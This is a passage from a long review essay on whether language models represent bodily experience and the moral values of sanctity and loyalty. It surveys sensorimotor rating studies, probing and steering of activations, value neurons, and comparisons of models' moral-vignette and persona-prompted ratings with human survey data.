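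The researchers then checked whether models and people drew on the same category for the same words. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. The models did no better in a second experiment, which used 236 other abstract words and had a ceiling of 0.91. Larger models did no better than small ones in either experiment. In the first experiment, the models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people did, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

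This gap looks bigger than it is because the ceilings measure agreement between whole panels. By the standard reliability formula the researchers use, one member of a panel of 30 in the second experiment would match a panel at only about 0.5. The models still scored below that, even though averaging over ten runs had removed much of the noise from their answers.

Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the verbal associations to training on next-word prediction. But the models had also gone through post-training, and an assistant's habit of defining things could produce the same pattern. Base models, which have not had post-training, are a better test of what prediction alone can do. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 67 of them, Llama 3 70B most closely. They gave Llama descriptions to match with a word,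 such as "Earth's natural satellite", and used its internal activity to predict how people rate things within a category, for example animals by speed or by size. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at more than 0.5 in 48 of 52 cases, and the median correlation was 0.82. In a separate test of similarity, the model did worst where people had judged similarity by colour or texture.

The two studies are compatible because one concerns familiar objects and the other abstract words, which models handled worse than concrete ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also point out that a model may not use this conceptual structure when it writes ordinary text. A model can therefore have much knowledge about bodily experience that appears only when a question requires it.

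Further training can also improve the ratings. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on Lancaster-style human ratings. Before this training, the model's ratings for sight were unrelated to people's (−0.08), although it can process pictures. The training raised agreement between the model and people on which words have similar sensory and motor profiles from 0.19 to 0.72 in English. Training on Dutch sensory ratings raised it to 0.58, and the English motor ratings improved as well.

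Training the model on questions and answers instead of ratings, however, hardly improved its ratings. The model trained on ratings may therefore have learned more about how to fill in such a scale than about the body. In any case, the ratings it was trained on were more human testimony, in the form of numbers.

### What people born blind know about colour

*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) tested ideas like Hume's view that a blind man could form no notion of colours. According to Barratt's summary for the British Psychological Society, blind people can infer things about the colour of a completely new object from what kind of object it is, much as sighted people do, and they almost certainly learned how from language. Other studies have found that blind people know that orange is more similar to yellow than to green.

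In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) gave blind people nearly the same task as the models. Seventeen Dutch speakers who had been blind from birth or early childhood and 17 sighted ones rated 100 nouns for the six senses. Here, too, the researchers asked what "people" experience, because they expected blind participants to answer zero for sight if asked about themselves. On a scale from 0 to 5, the blind group's ratings for sight averaged 4.09 and the sighted group's 4.36, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. The blind group gave higher ratings for touch than the sighted group did.

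Blind people's knowledge of colour differs slightly from that of sighted people. Speed and colleagues mention an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. This resembles the models that rate emotions well but seldom mention them. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people also consider red heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

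These studies count against Hume's claim about the blind man, since the man's notion of colour would be incomplete but far from empty. They are weaker evidence about models, because a blind person has all the other senses and can understand a "warm" colour partly through heat. She also learned to talk from people who touched her, took turns with her and reacted to her. A chatbot has no bodily states, and *Shared worlds, shared minds*, a paper on physically and socially embedded AI, stresses that living things learn what matters to them by sensing their own.

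Language models learn from far more text than a person does. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. Language can make up for a missing sense in someone who has a body, but it doesn't follow that more language can make up for having no body at all.

### The "body gap" proposal

*Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025; published in *Neuron* in 2026) distinguishes external embodiment, which is acting in the world as a robot does, from internal embodiment, which is keeping track of one's own condition. It argues that internal embodiment is what models lack most. UCLA Health's announcement of the paper, *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, calls this lack a "body gap". The paper proposes giving models internal variables such as energy,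 heat stress and arousal, which would change over time and affect which actions are rewarding for the model.

Kadambi and colleagues also propose tests. In one, a model would have to "rest" or look for "food" even when this interfered with its task. In another, one model's condition would affect another's, and researchers would observe whether one helped the other. The paper reports no such model and no test results.

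The team did test the perception of movement. The paper's one illustration is a picture of a few dots at the joints of a human figure, which Gemini 2.0 identified as a constellation. Some newer models recognised the figure, but failed when the researchers rotated it by 20 degrees. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, using moving dot figures performing 228 actions. On questions with three options, where guessing gives 33%, six models including GPT-5 scored between 26% and 48%, while two people scored about 93%.

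The models received only eight small frames from each clip, which may explain part of their failure. More importantly, recognising a dancer from dots involves seeing other bodies, so it is weak evidence about whether a system needs hunger or fatigue of its own. UCLA Health attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience, but also mentions that newborns can recognise such figures, which suggests an innate readiness more than a lifetime of practice.

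The paper cites simulations that are closer to its main idea, in which artificial agents helped one another only when their internal states were linked, so that trouble for one was also trouble for the other. The agents were not language models, but the result is relevant to loyalty, which also involves having a stake in how others fare.

### Disgust, attachment and bowing

Sanctity depends heavily on disgust, and disgust is partly a sensation in the stomach. In the study by Xu, Peng and colleagues, most of the models did poorly on interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body. On pleasantness and excitement, all four models agreed with individual people better than people agreed with one another. On interoception, GPT-3.5 fell short of the agreement between people by 1.84 standard deviations, PaLM by 3.46 and Gemini by 4.06. GPT-4 fell short by only 0.11, so a model without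 a body does not necessarily have this difficulty.

The newer ratings by Chlapanis and colleagues don't settle how well current models do on this point, because their "internal" scales cover emotion, thought and morality but not nausea. A model may therefore represent defilement as bad and upsetting but capture less of how it feels in the body. Their open task suggests that a model might also leave out feelings it could describe if asked about them. For example, it might explain why a family won't eat from a plate that has touched pork by citing the rule, without mentioning revulsion. This is a guess, because these studies tested single words and not moral judgements.

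Text should convey loyalty more easily, since loyalty is largely social and emotional. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.83 on the social scale, and much smaller models did about as well. Such a score shows that a model can identify which words have to do with other people, but not that it has any attachment to those people.

Respect for elders and gods may be harder to learn from text than the examples of disgust and attachment suggest, because people practise it with their bodies. They bow, kneel, wash and cover their heads, and the models' ratings still differ most from people's on movement.

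## How sanctity and loyalty are encoded inside models

Ratings of single words show what a model has learned about bodies and feelings, but people usually express sanctity and loyalty in whole sentences, often without naming them. Researchers can use such sentences to test fairly directly whether a model recognises these values in a text and whether it encodes them in its internal activity, which are two of the six senses of "represent".

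### Recognising the foundations in text

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with nearly 700 human annotators. The annotators had labelled more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages for the five original moral foundations. They often disagreed, so no single set of labels could be assumed correct. The researchers therefore used a statistical method that jointly estimates which foundations each text expresses and how reliable each annotator is. The method gives more weight to annotators whose labels usually match the consensus, and it treated each model as another annotator.

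The main score was balanced accuracy. For sanctity, this is the average of the share of sanctity texts that received the label and the share of other texts that did not, so someone who never used the label would score 50%. The three models averaged 84.3% on sanctity and 81.6% on loyalty, while human averages for these two foundations ranged from 62% to 72%, depending on the collection. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model tested only on news, did about as well as the average person.

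Models and people made different kinds of error. The table averages the three models' error rates.

| Foundation and texts | Missed by models | Missed by people | False alarms, models | False alarms, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity, Reddit | 18% | 55% | 8% | 4% |
| Sanctity, Twitter | 17% | 59% | 8% | 7% |
| Sanctity, news | 39% | 61% | 3% | 14% |
| Loyalty, Reddit | 9% | 52% | 22% | 5% |
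| Loyalty, Twitter | 19% | 47% | 21% | 9% |
| Loyalty, news | 27% | 59% | 13% | 16% |

The false alarms for loyalty matter more than they seem to, because few comments express loyalty. If 50 out of 1,000 Reddit comments expressed it, at these rates the models would find about 45 of them but would also mislabel more than 200 of the other 950. A model can therefore beat most annotators on balanced accuracy even though most of the comments it labels "loyalty" don't express it.

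Skorski and Landowska suggest that people overlook a good deal of moral content. An independent expert reviewed a selection of posts where a model had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and mostly agreed with the model. One of their examples is less convincing. A commenter was angry that a therapist had told a friend what she knew, and Claude marked all five foundations. It included sanctity on the grounds that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred, which stretches the concept well beyond contamination and holiness. Another reason for caution is that all three collections had been public for years when the developers trained these models, so some of the labels may have been in the training text.

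Models did worse on sanctity in an earlier benchmark, *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which turned the Moral Foundations Vignettes into 1,160 scenes, each a generated picture with a speech bubble for the main character. Models had to decide whether the behaviour was wrong, name the foundation it breached, and choose which of two lines they would say in the character's place. Sanctity was the lowest-scoring foundation for 16 of the 27 models. GPT-5, added in a later version, scored 64% on sanctity, 70% on loyalty and 91% on fairness, where guessing would give 38%. The models often classified breaches of the binding foundations as breaches of care or fairness, or judged the behaviour acceptable.

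Yan and colleagues suspect that developers concentrate on preventing harm and bias, and that they handle sanctity cautiously because it touches on sex and religion. But the score combines three tasks, and only one is recognition. A model that correctly identified a breach of sanctity but rated it harmless would lose points. The test material also differs, because a tweet that calls marriage sacred names the value, whereas viewers have to infer it from a picture of a man with a frozen chicken. All of these models are more than a year old, so the scores are useful mainly for showing that recognition depends on the task.

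### Activations and directions

A model could label sanctity correctly by reacting to a few telltale words. To find out whether it has anything more general, researchers look at its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each successive layer of processing. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the points for texts about sanctity tend to lie to one side of the points for other texts, the line from the other points to the sanctity points gives a direction for sanctity.

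Yu and colleagues find this direction by subtracting one average from another. They feed the model a set of sentences that breach sanctity and record the activations at the last token of each. They do the same with a comparison set, such as sentences about people who break mere conventions. If *a* is the average of the first set and *b* the average of the second, the direction is

*v* = (*a* − *b*) / |*a* − *b*|

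where the division by the length of *a* − *b* gives *v* a length of 1. A new text with activations *h* then gets the score

*s* = *v* · *h*

which is its projection, meaning how far it lies along the direction.

In a simplified model with two numbers per token, two sentences about sanctity might lie at (5, 6) and (7, 6), and two about conventions at (2, 3) and (4, 1). The averages are (6, 6) and (3, 2). Their difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). If a post about a desecrated grave lies at (5, 5), its score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. A post about wearing pyjamas to the office that lies at (4, 2) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The sanctity average scores 8.4 and the conventions average 3.4, so the grave post is closer to sanctity and the pyjamas post is closer to conventions.

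Steering uses the same direction to change the activations. If a researcher adds twice the direction, (1.2, 1.6), to the activations for the pyjamas, the point moves to (5.2, 3.6) and its score rises from 4 to 6. The rest of the model then runs as if the text had been more about sanctity, and the researcher observes the effect on the output.

### Directions for sanctity and loyalty in 14 models

Yu and colleagues applied this method to seven base models and their post-trained versions. The models are from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so they are much weaker than current commercial models. To get enough sentences, the researchers used GPT-5 mini to expand the original set of vignettes to over 200 for each foundation, plus a similar number about conventions.

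They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled. The model received only the text of each post. If the sanctity direction captured only the style of the vignettes, posts labelled "sanctity" should have scored no higher on it than non-moral posts.

The labelled posts scored higher in all 35 pairings of a base model with a foundation. The standardised distance, which is roughly the gap between the two groups of scores divided by the spread within each group, ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 and was highest for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B. Authority had the highest median distance across the base models (0.39), and loyalty had the lowest (0.24).

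These differences are real but small. In the median base model, a randomly chosen loyalty post scored higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even the distance of 0.71 for sanctity corresponds to roughly 69%, if the scores follow bell curves. These figures also somewhat overstate the differences, because for each pairing the researchers report the layer with the largest gap and leave out layers where the gap is reversed. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, loyalty posts stayed near the baseline through all the late layers. A single direction evidently captures only part of what a reader sees in an ordinary Reddit post, and captures the least for loyalty.

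Still, the base models already had these directions, and post-training changed them differently in each family. It strengthened the sanctity direction in Mistral by 0.25 and the care direction in Llama 3.1 8B by 0.35, while in Qwen2.5-7B all five foundations became less distinct. Some of the declines may come from the method, since the researchers compared the models at the layer where the base model had done best. Post-training also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models, where the share of layers with a direction pointing the wrong way fell from 33% to 4% in the smaller model and from 25% to 3% in the larger.

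Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions consist of. These are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very large stock, in the hope that each feature has one recognisable meaning. Care broke down into features such as physical suffering and emotional distress. The few features they could assign to sanctity included one for health, immunity and freedom from disease, and one for the religious and moral education of Christian children. The first fits the idea that sanctity grew out of avoiding disease, and the second suggests that the direction isn't only about disgusting acts. The researchers found no feature that clearly represented loyalty, which they attributed to having searched only 50,000 documents.

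Yu and colleagues then steered the models by adding each direction to the activations, or subtracting it, in seven steps of up to 20% of the activations' usual size, and had each model answer the MFQ-2. They calculated scores from the probability the model assigned to each rating from 1 to 5, rather than from a written answer, so a model split evenly between 4 and 5 would score 4.5. In 68 of the 70 pairings of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose and fell almost linearly with the amount added or subtracted. The two exceptions were care and authority in one Qwen model, so sanctity and loyalty scores responded in every model. In the 11 models the researchers checked, steering lowered accuracy on a standard general-knowledge exam by at most 2.25 percentage points.

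Loyalty was again harder to move than sanctity. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the same size of push changed the sanctity score more than twice as much as the loyalty score. Pushing along the ten autoencoder features closest to loyalty worked better than pushing along the loyalty direction itself. Yu and colleagues infer that post-training had partly absorbed loyalty into the model's general representation of social norms without erasing it.

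### Six probes and what they share

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used a different method, training six linear classifiers called probes, one for each foundation including liberty. A probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to classify the text as, say, about loyalty or not. The weights form a direction. He used three base models from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its training data and intermediate versions of its models. For each foundation, he had 40 pairs of sentences, each matching a moral sentence with a similar neutral one.

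All six probes reached perfect accuracy in at least one layer. Reblitz-Richardson gives this little weight, because each test involved only 16 sentences, and a score of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. He was more interested in the angles between the directions. If the six directions nearly coincided, with cosines close to 1, the model would have only a general detector for moral content. If they were all at right angles, with cosines of 0, sanctity and loyalty would have no more in common inside the model than any two unrelated topics.

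The average cosine was 0.26, so the directions are clearly distinct but partly aligned. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six probes the same way for non-moral concepts such as tense, grammatical number and positive sentiment, and their average cosine was 0.013. The foundations therefore share something that these other concepts lack. It is less certain that this is morality, because people write about betrayal and defilement with strong feelings, and the shared part could be emotional charge. He proposes a control that would decide this, using emotional but non-moral sentences, but says he has not run it.

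He also tracked the directions through training. Before training, their average cosine was 0.06 and the probes performed at chance. The cosine rose to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell to 0.29 over the next 31,000 as the foundations became more distinct. Since the probes failed on the untrained network, with its random weights, they were detecting something the model had learned from its training text.

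Reblitz-Richardson also tested dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours of agony. He trained a new probe for each of the 15 possible conflicts and checked how much of its direction came from the two foundations involved. They accounted for about 12%, compared with 4% for unrelated pairs of foundations. In most cases both foundations contributed about equally, but sanctity contributed more than fairness when those two conflicted. He concludes that the model represents the conflict rather than a verdict. The remaining 88% leaves room for other readings, and he thinks much of it reflects the narrative style of the dilemmas.

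### Why the two studies read the structure differently

Neither study found the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) grouped together inside its models. Reblitz-Richardson clustered the six directions and found no layer where they split into individualizing and binding foundations. Care and sanctity were the most consistent pair, falling in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers. He suggests that both are about protecting something vulnerable, people in the case of care and sacred things in the case of sanctity.

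His own figures weaken the case for pairing care with sanctity. He lists all the cosines for three layers, and in each one the sanctity direction is closest to the authority direction. Care and sanctity may often fall in the same cluster partly because loyalty, authority and liberty lie close together and neither care nor sanctity belongs with them.

He also ran a significance test for the binding group, but it could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The test compares the predicted split with every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. There are 20 such assignments, but each split appears twice because the order of the groups doesn't matter, so only ten are distinct. Even if the predicted split fitted best, the *p*-value would be 2/20 = 0.10. The values he observed were 0.40 or higher, so the predicted split never ranked better than fourth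 out of ten. This doesn't support the binding group but, as he acknowledges, it can't rule out a weak one.

Yu and colleagues measured how well directions separate each pair of foundations. Sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models, while loyalty and authority were barely separated in all 14. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the distance was 0.82 between sanctity and authority and 0.07 between loyalty and authority. Fairness was usually closer to authority than to care. Overall, care was on one side, sanctity on another, and fairness, loyalty and authority were close together in the middle.

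In both studies, loyalty lies close to authority and sanctity lies away from that pair, but the researchers drew different conclusions because they compared the foundations with different things. Reblitz-Richardson contrasted moral sentences with neutral ones, which keeps whatever all moral sentences have in common, and this shared part became his main finding. Yu and colleagues contrasted one foundation with another, which cancels out the shared part and leaves the differences. They conclude that models encode several distinct moral dimensions, and count this as support for theories with several foundations over the theory that all moral judgement is about harm.

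That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Someone who traces all wrongs to harm can agree that desecration and treason are different topics, and any model that predicts text has to distinguish topics. They could also point to the shared component in Reblitz-Richardson's probes. Yu and colleagues write more cautiously in their appendix that the arrangement does not directly test the theory as an account of human minds. They also note that the binding group isn't stable among people. Atari and colleagues found that the foundations relate to each other differently from country to country.

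The near-merger of loyalty and authority is more relevant to what these models have learned about loyalty. Yu and colleagues suggest that both stages of training reward compliance, which would lead models to represent the two values similarly. The vignettes may also contribute. An employee who jokes with competitors about his company breaks a rule of his job as well as a bond of loyalty, and so does an ambassador who mocks his own country. A model could classify both cases correctly by treating loyalty as a kind of duty to an organisation. It would then miss the Kraków teacher's objection to the ambassador's joke, which has little to do with the terms of his employment.

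### Neurons for tradition and conformity

Some researchers look for values in single neurons, the individual units inside a layer, and most of this work uses Schwartz's values. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied his four broad groups of values, including conservation, which covers tradition, conformity and security. They gave a model a description of someone who holds these values, or of someone who holds the opposite, told it to become that person, and asked it about everyday situations. They counted a neuron as a conservation neuron if it was active at least three percentage points more often when the model played someone with conservation values than when it played someone with the opposite values.

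In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 0.4% of the 14,336 neurons in each layer were linked to values, and most of these were in the middle layers. When Su and colleagues amplified the neurons for a value and suppressed those for its opposite, the model's free-form answers to questions about everyday life shifted towards that value, as graded from 1 to 5 by another language model. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no significant effect, which makes their causal claim more convincing. However, the claim covers conservation as a whole, so the effect can't be credited to tradition alone.

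The researchers found the neurons by telling the model to play a character, so the neurons might reflect the acting more than any leaning of the model's own. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) separates neurons involved in values a model expresses unprompted, neurons involved in values a prompt asks for, and neurons involved in both. For tradition, the shared neurons include two that respond to religion and religious practice, and one that responds to veterans and experienced leaders. Two of the neurons involved only when a prompt asks for tradition respond to heritage and to the loss of customs over time. But the neurons specific to unprompted tradition include one for the word "standard" and one for place names. One of the shared neurons for conformity responds to warnings, consent and official approval.

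The neurons for place names and for the word "standard" are hard to interpret as parts of a value. They may help produce sentences that happen to express a traditional attitude. The neurons that are easier to interpret respond to subjects such as religion or ancestry, but a text can mention religion in order to mock it. If a model values tradition in some sense, that must depend on the way many such neurons work together.

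### Whether the model uses what researchers can read

A probe can find information about sanctity in a model's activations that the model doesn't use when it writes. Reblitz-Richardson says that his directions show where information is readable, not whether the model uses it. When he removed a moral foundation's direction from a larger model, its continuations of texts about that foundation worsened more than its other continuations did. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, which grew as he added more of it. He calls the result preliminary because he didn't repeat the test with random directions.

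Yu and colleagues partly answer the same objection with steering. If adding the sanctity direction raises the sanctity score, the direction can influence the answer. But their 68 successes out of 70 are weaker evidence than they seem, because small pushes tend to produce roughly straight-line changes whatever the direction, and the researchers chose the layer with the steepest rise for each pairing. They don't report how random directions would have performed under the same rules. A direction that made a model agree more with any statement would also raise the score.

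They have some evidence against that last possibility. In a separate test, they steered the models from authority toward care and gave them a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire. They scored answers relative to each model's average rating, so that agreeing with everything would make no difference. The steering should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. Each of the four moved in the predicted direction in 10 or 11 of the 14 models, but political self-description did so in only four. The test is a good one, but it steered between authority and care, so it supports the directions for sanctity and loyalty only indirectly.

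Language models wrote most of the sentences, which is a separate reason for doubt. GPT-5 mini expanded the vignettes for Yu and colleagues, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentence pairs for Reblitz-Richardson. A model may use characteristic phrasing for each foundation that another model can easily detect. Yu and colleagues had experts check every generated vignette, and 39 participants rated the new ones about as morally wrong as the originals (3.31 against 3.45 on a scale up to 5). The Reddit posts are a better safeguard because people wrote and labelled them, but the separation with those posts was modest.

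Reblitz-Richardson repeated his analysis with 30 of the original, human-written vignettes. The six directions again pointed partly the same way. The sanctity direction from the vignettes had a cosine of 0.20 with the one from his own sentences, and the two loyalty directions had a cosine of 0.17. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would seldom exceed 0.05, so the agreement is very unlikely to be chance. It is slight, though, and part of it may come from the component that all the foundations share. The two sets of sentences about sanctity gave largely different directions, which suggests that each direction depends a good deal on the particular subjects of its sentences.

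This limits how far the results count against the strong version of the argument from experience, which holds that a model without experience can't represent these values in any sense. Models trained to predict text have internal patterns that distinguish sanctity from other moral concerns, carry over from invented scenes to what people write on Reddit, and can change a model's answers. This evidence contradicts the strong version unless its defenders can show that the patterns track only subject matter. They could test this with texts that share a subject but express different values, such as a pathologist's report on a corpse and a complaint about how a hospital treated one. If the sanctity direction didn't distinguish the two, that would support their position.

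Yu and colleagues measured the effect of steering with a questionnaire, which they list as a limitation. Steering that makes a model rate chastity as more important may not change how it advises a couple or what it writes for a priest. Su and colleagues graded free answers, which are closer to ordinary use, but they worked with Schwartz's broad groups of values. None of these researchers steered a model towards sanctity and then tested it on a practical task, such as planning the food for a Muslim family's funeral.

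## The weight models give to loyalty, authority and sanctity

Adding a sanctity direction to a model's activations can raise its sanctity score on a questionnaire, but that doesn't show how severely the model ordinarily judges breaches of sanctity. A model can represent a value without giving it much weight, and the same is true of people. A pacifist historian, for example, may know more about military loyalty than most soldiers do but be less bothered by desertion.

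The weight a model gives to a value is how severely it judges a breach compared with how severely people judge the same breach. Some vignettes describe worse acts than others. Americans rate the disloyal acts in the Moral Foundations Vignettes as milder than the acts of physical cruelty, so a model's mild rating of a disloyal act indicates a low weight only if it is milder than theirs. This comparison doesn't assume that people's ratings are correct.

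### How the models' ratings differ from Americans'

Kirgis made this comparison in November 2025 with 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. He gave them 116 vignettes, one at a time so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones, and asked them to rate each from 0 to 4. The human ratings came from a study published in 2015 that used a nationally representative sample of Americans.

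He put each question to most of the models ten times and averaged the answers. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, he could instead weight the possible ratings by the probabilities the model gave them. He then calculated, for each company and foundation,

Δ = (1/*n*) Σ (*s* − *h*)

where *s* is the models' rating of a vignette, *h* is the average American rating of the same vignette, and *n* is the number of vignettes for that foundation. Suppose Americans rate three loyalty vignettes at 2.4, 1.9 and 2.6, and a company's models rate them at 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. The differences are −0.9, −0.3 and −0.9, so Δ is −0.7, and the models judge disloyalty about two-thirds of a point too mildly by American standards.

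On average, the models rated breaches of care, fairness and liberty more severely than Americans did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. A general tendency to give low ratings would have lowered all six ratings, so the difference reflects the models' priorities. The gap was largest for loyalty, which OpenAI's models rated especially low. Most companies' models also gave almost no weight to mere breaches of convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Only the models from xAI and Meta rated these at least as severely as Americans did.

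Models that were strict about loyalty tended to be strict about authority and sanctity as well. These three "binding" foundations therefore group together across models, although researchers did not find them grouped inside a single model. Strictness about care was not strongly correlated with strictness about fairness. Models that were strict about care tended to be strict about sanctity and authority, and Kirgis attributes this to companies' efforts to prevent offensive output of any kind.

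Kirgis also found that more capable models were further from the American ratings. Recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the furthest. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer, as were most companies' smaller and earlier models. The more capable models put less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty. He had expected this kind of shift because he thought reasoning encourages a model to consider trade-offs instead of applying rules strictly.

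Kirgis calls his results preliminary because they depend on one survey of people and a fairly small set of vignettes. The survey is also about ten years older than the models, and Americans may have changed their minds about some of these acts.

### Other tests with the vignettes

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave 90 of the vignettes to GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek-V3. Each model rated the whole set five times, in a different order each time. Breaches of loyalty again received the lowest average rating, 1.50, and breaches of fairness the highest, 2.86. All six models rated breaches of the individualizing foundations as worse than breaches of the binding ones. The difference ranged from 0.53 points for Grok to 0.93 for Claude.

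The study had no human ratings for comparison, so these gaps don't measure weight as defined above. The low average for the binding foundations also comes mainly from loyalty and authority, which scored much lower than sanctity. Mistral rated breaches of sanctity at 2.74, practically the same as breaches of fairness (2.75), and Gemini rated them slightly above breaches of care (2.36 against 2.31). Kirgis's models judged breaches of sanctity more mildly than Americans did, but a model can do that and still judge them harshly, because the acts in these vignettes are revolting and Americans condemn them too.

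The models also rated sanctity more consistently than loyalty. About 90% of the variation in Grok's sanctity ratings came from stable differences between vignettes, and the rest came from changes between rounds. For Gemini's loyalty ratings, the stable share was only 5%. This contrast arises partly because when a model rates nearly every loyalty vignette 1 or 2, even small changes between rounds outweigh the differences between vignettes. Still, Gemini evidently did not rank the disloyal acts consistently.

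Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested newer models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4. They showed each model two breaches at a time and asked which was worse. They used seven kinds of breach, including liberty and splitting care into physical and emotional care. They compared every kind with every other at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders.

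When the researchers averaged all of each model's choices, four of the five models had a clear ranking. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study of the same design. Sanctity came second or third, ahead of fairness, and authority came fifth or sixth. But the researchers could only roughly match the breaches for severity. At every level, people had rated the physical harm as worse than the disloyalty, so a model could reproduce much of this ranking by recognising which act was more serious.

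The individual choices were much less orderly than the averages. In 24 of 60 sets, the model's choices were circular, for example rating a betrayal worse than an insult, the insult worse than a desecration, and the desecration worse than the betrayal. Swapping which breach came first often changed the ranking. In one set, Grok ranked sanctity second and loyalty last, but with the order swapped it ranked loyalty third and sanctity last. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, but its results stayed the same at only three of the six levels.

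A model's average weight for loyalty can therefore describe its general leaning without predicting which of two wrongs it will judge worse in a given case. Kirgis avoided order effects by showing one vignette at a time. Wasson and colleagues also had to switch off the models' reasoning to read the probabilities, and a model that reasons first might choose more consistently.

### Asking a model to be conservative

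Persona prompting, which instructs a model to answer as a given kind of person would, tests how well the model can estimate a group's values. If a model rates loyalty low because it has learned too little about people who value loyalty, it should also answer badly when prompted to answer as one of them.

Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, had models write short moral justifications as a liberal or as a conservative would, for 3,000 everyday scenarios. He counted the words associated with each moral foundation, using three dictionaries. Across four models, 49 of the 60 comparisons went in the expected direction, with more loyalty, authority and sanctity words in the "conservative" justifications and more care and fairness words in the "liberal" ones. The other 11 differences were all smaller than one percentage point. One of the four models was OPT, a base model from Meta, and the effect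 grew with size in the OPT family. OPT had no post-training, so its conservative vocabulary came from text alone.

Language models can imitate people's moral vocabulary more easily than their moral priorities. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave an older moral foundations questionnaire to early models, including a version of GPT-3 called DaVinci2. With no assigned persona, DaVinci2's answers were closest to those of conservative volunteers. When told it was politically conservative, its answers moved further from those of real conservatives because it gave less weight to fairness, which conservatives also value. The researchers suggest that the model had absorbed "a sort of caricature" of conservatism from its training text.

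The caricature also affected how much the model gave in a simulated appeal for a children's charity. DaVinci2 offered an average of $96 as a liberal and $24 as a conservative. As a conservative, it usually refused to give anything, although the researchers cite evidence that American conservatives donate more than liberals.

*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek and an uncensored version of the open model Vicuna in three ways. In the first, the models rated their agreement with moral statements without any persona. In the second, they answered from the perspective of a liberal or a conservative. In the third, they played characters based on survey data about each side, such as John Davidson, a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a struggling hardware store in small-town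 Iowa. The researchers compared the answers with those of 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives from a study published in 2009.

The table shows how many points higher the models' average agreement was than that of the human conservatives, on a six-point scale. The published figures have inconsistent signs, but their sizes are consistent with each other only if the models scored higher throughout. The researchers also describe the conservative personas this way.

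| Foundation | No persona | "Conservative" label | Conservative characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Authority | 0.48 | 0.44 | 1.38 |
| Sanctity | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Care | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.29 |

With the plain label, the models agreed too much with everything, by 0.4 to 0.8 points, but kept the foundations roughly in proportion. The conservative characters also distorted the proportions, raising loyalty, authority and sanctity and lowering care and fairness. They scored above the conservatives in the survey by 2.3 standard deviations on sanctity and 2.6 on authority. The liberal characters scored below real liberals on all three binding foundations, most of all on authority.

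Some of the excess may come from the characters. One is a young factory worker in rural Missouri whose father tells him he is at least working with his hands "like a real man should". A real person with that background might well put more weight on authority than a conservative who volunteers for psychology studies online. A fair test would compare each character with people of the same age, religion and schooling, though 1.4 points would be a large gap even then.

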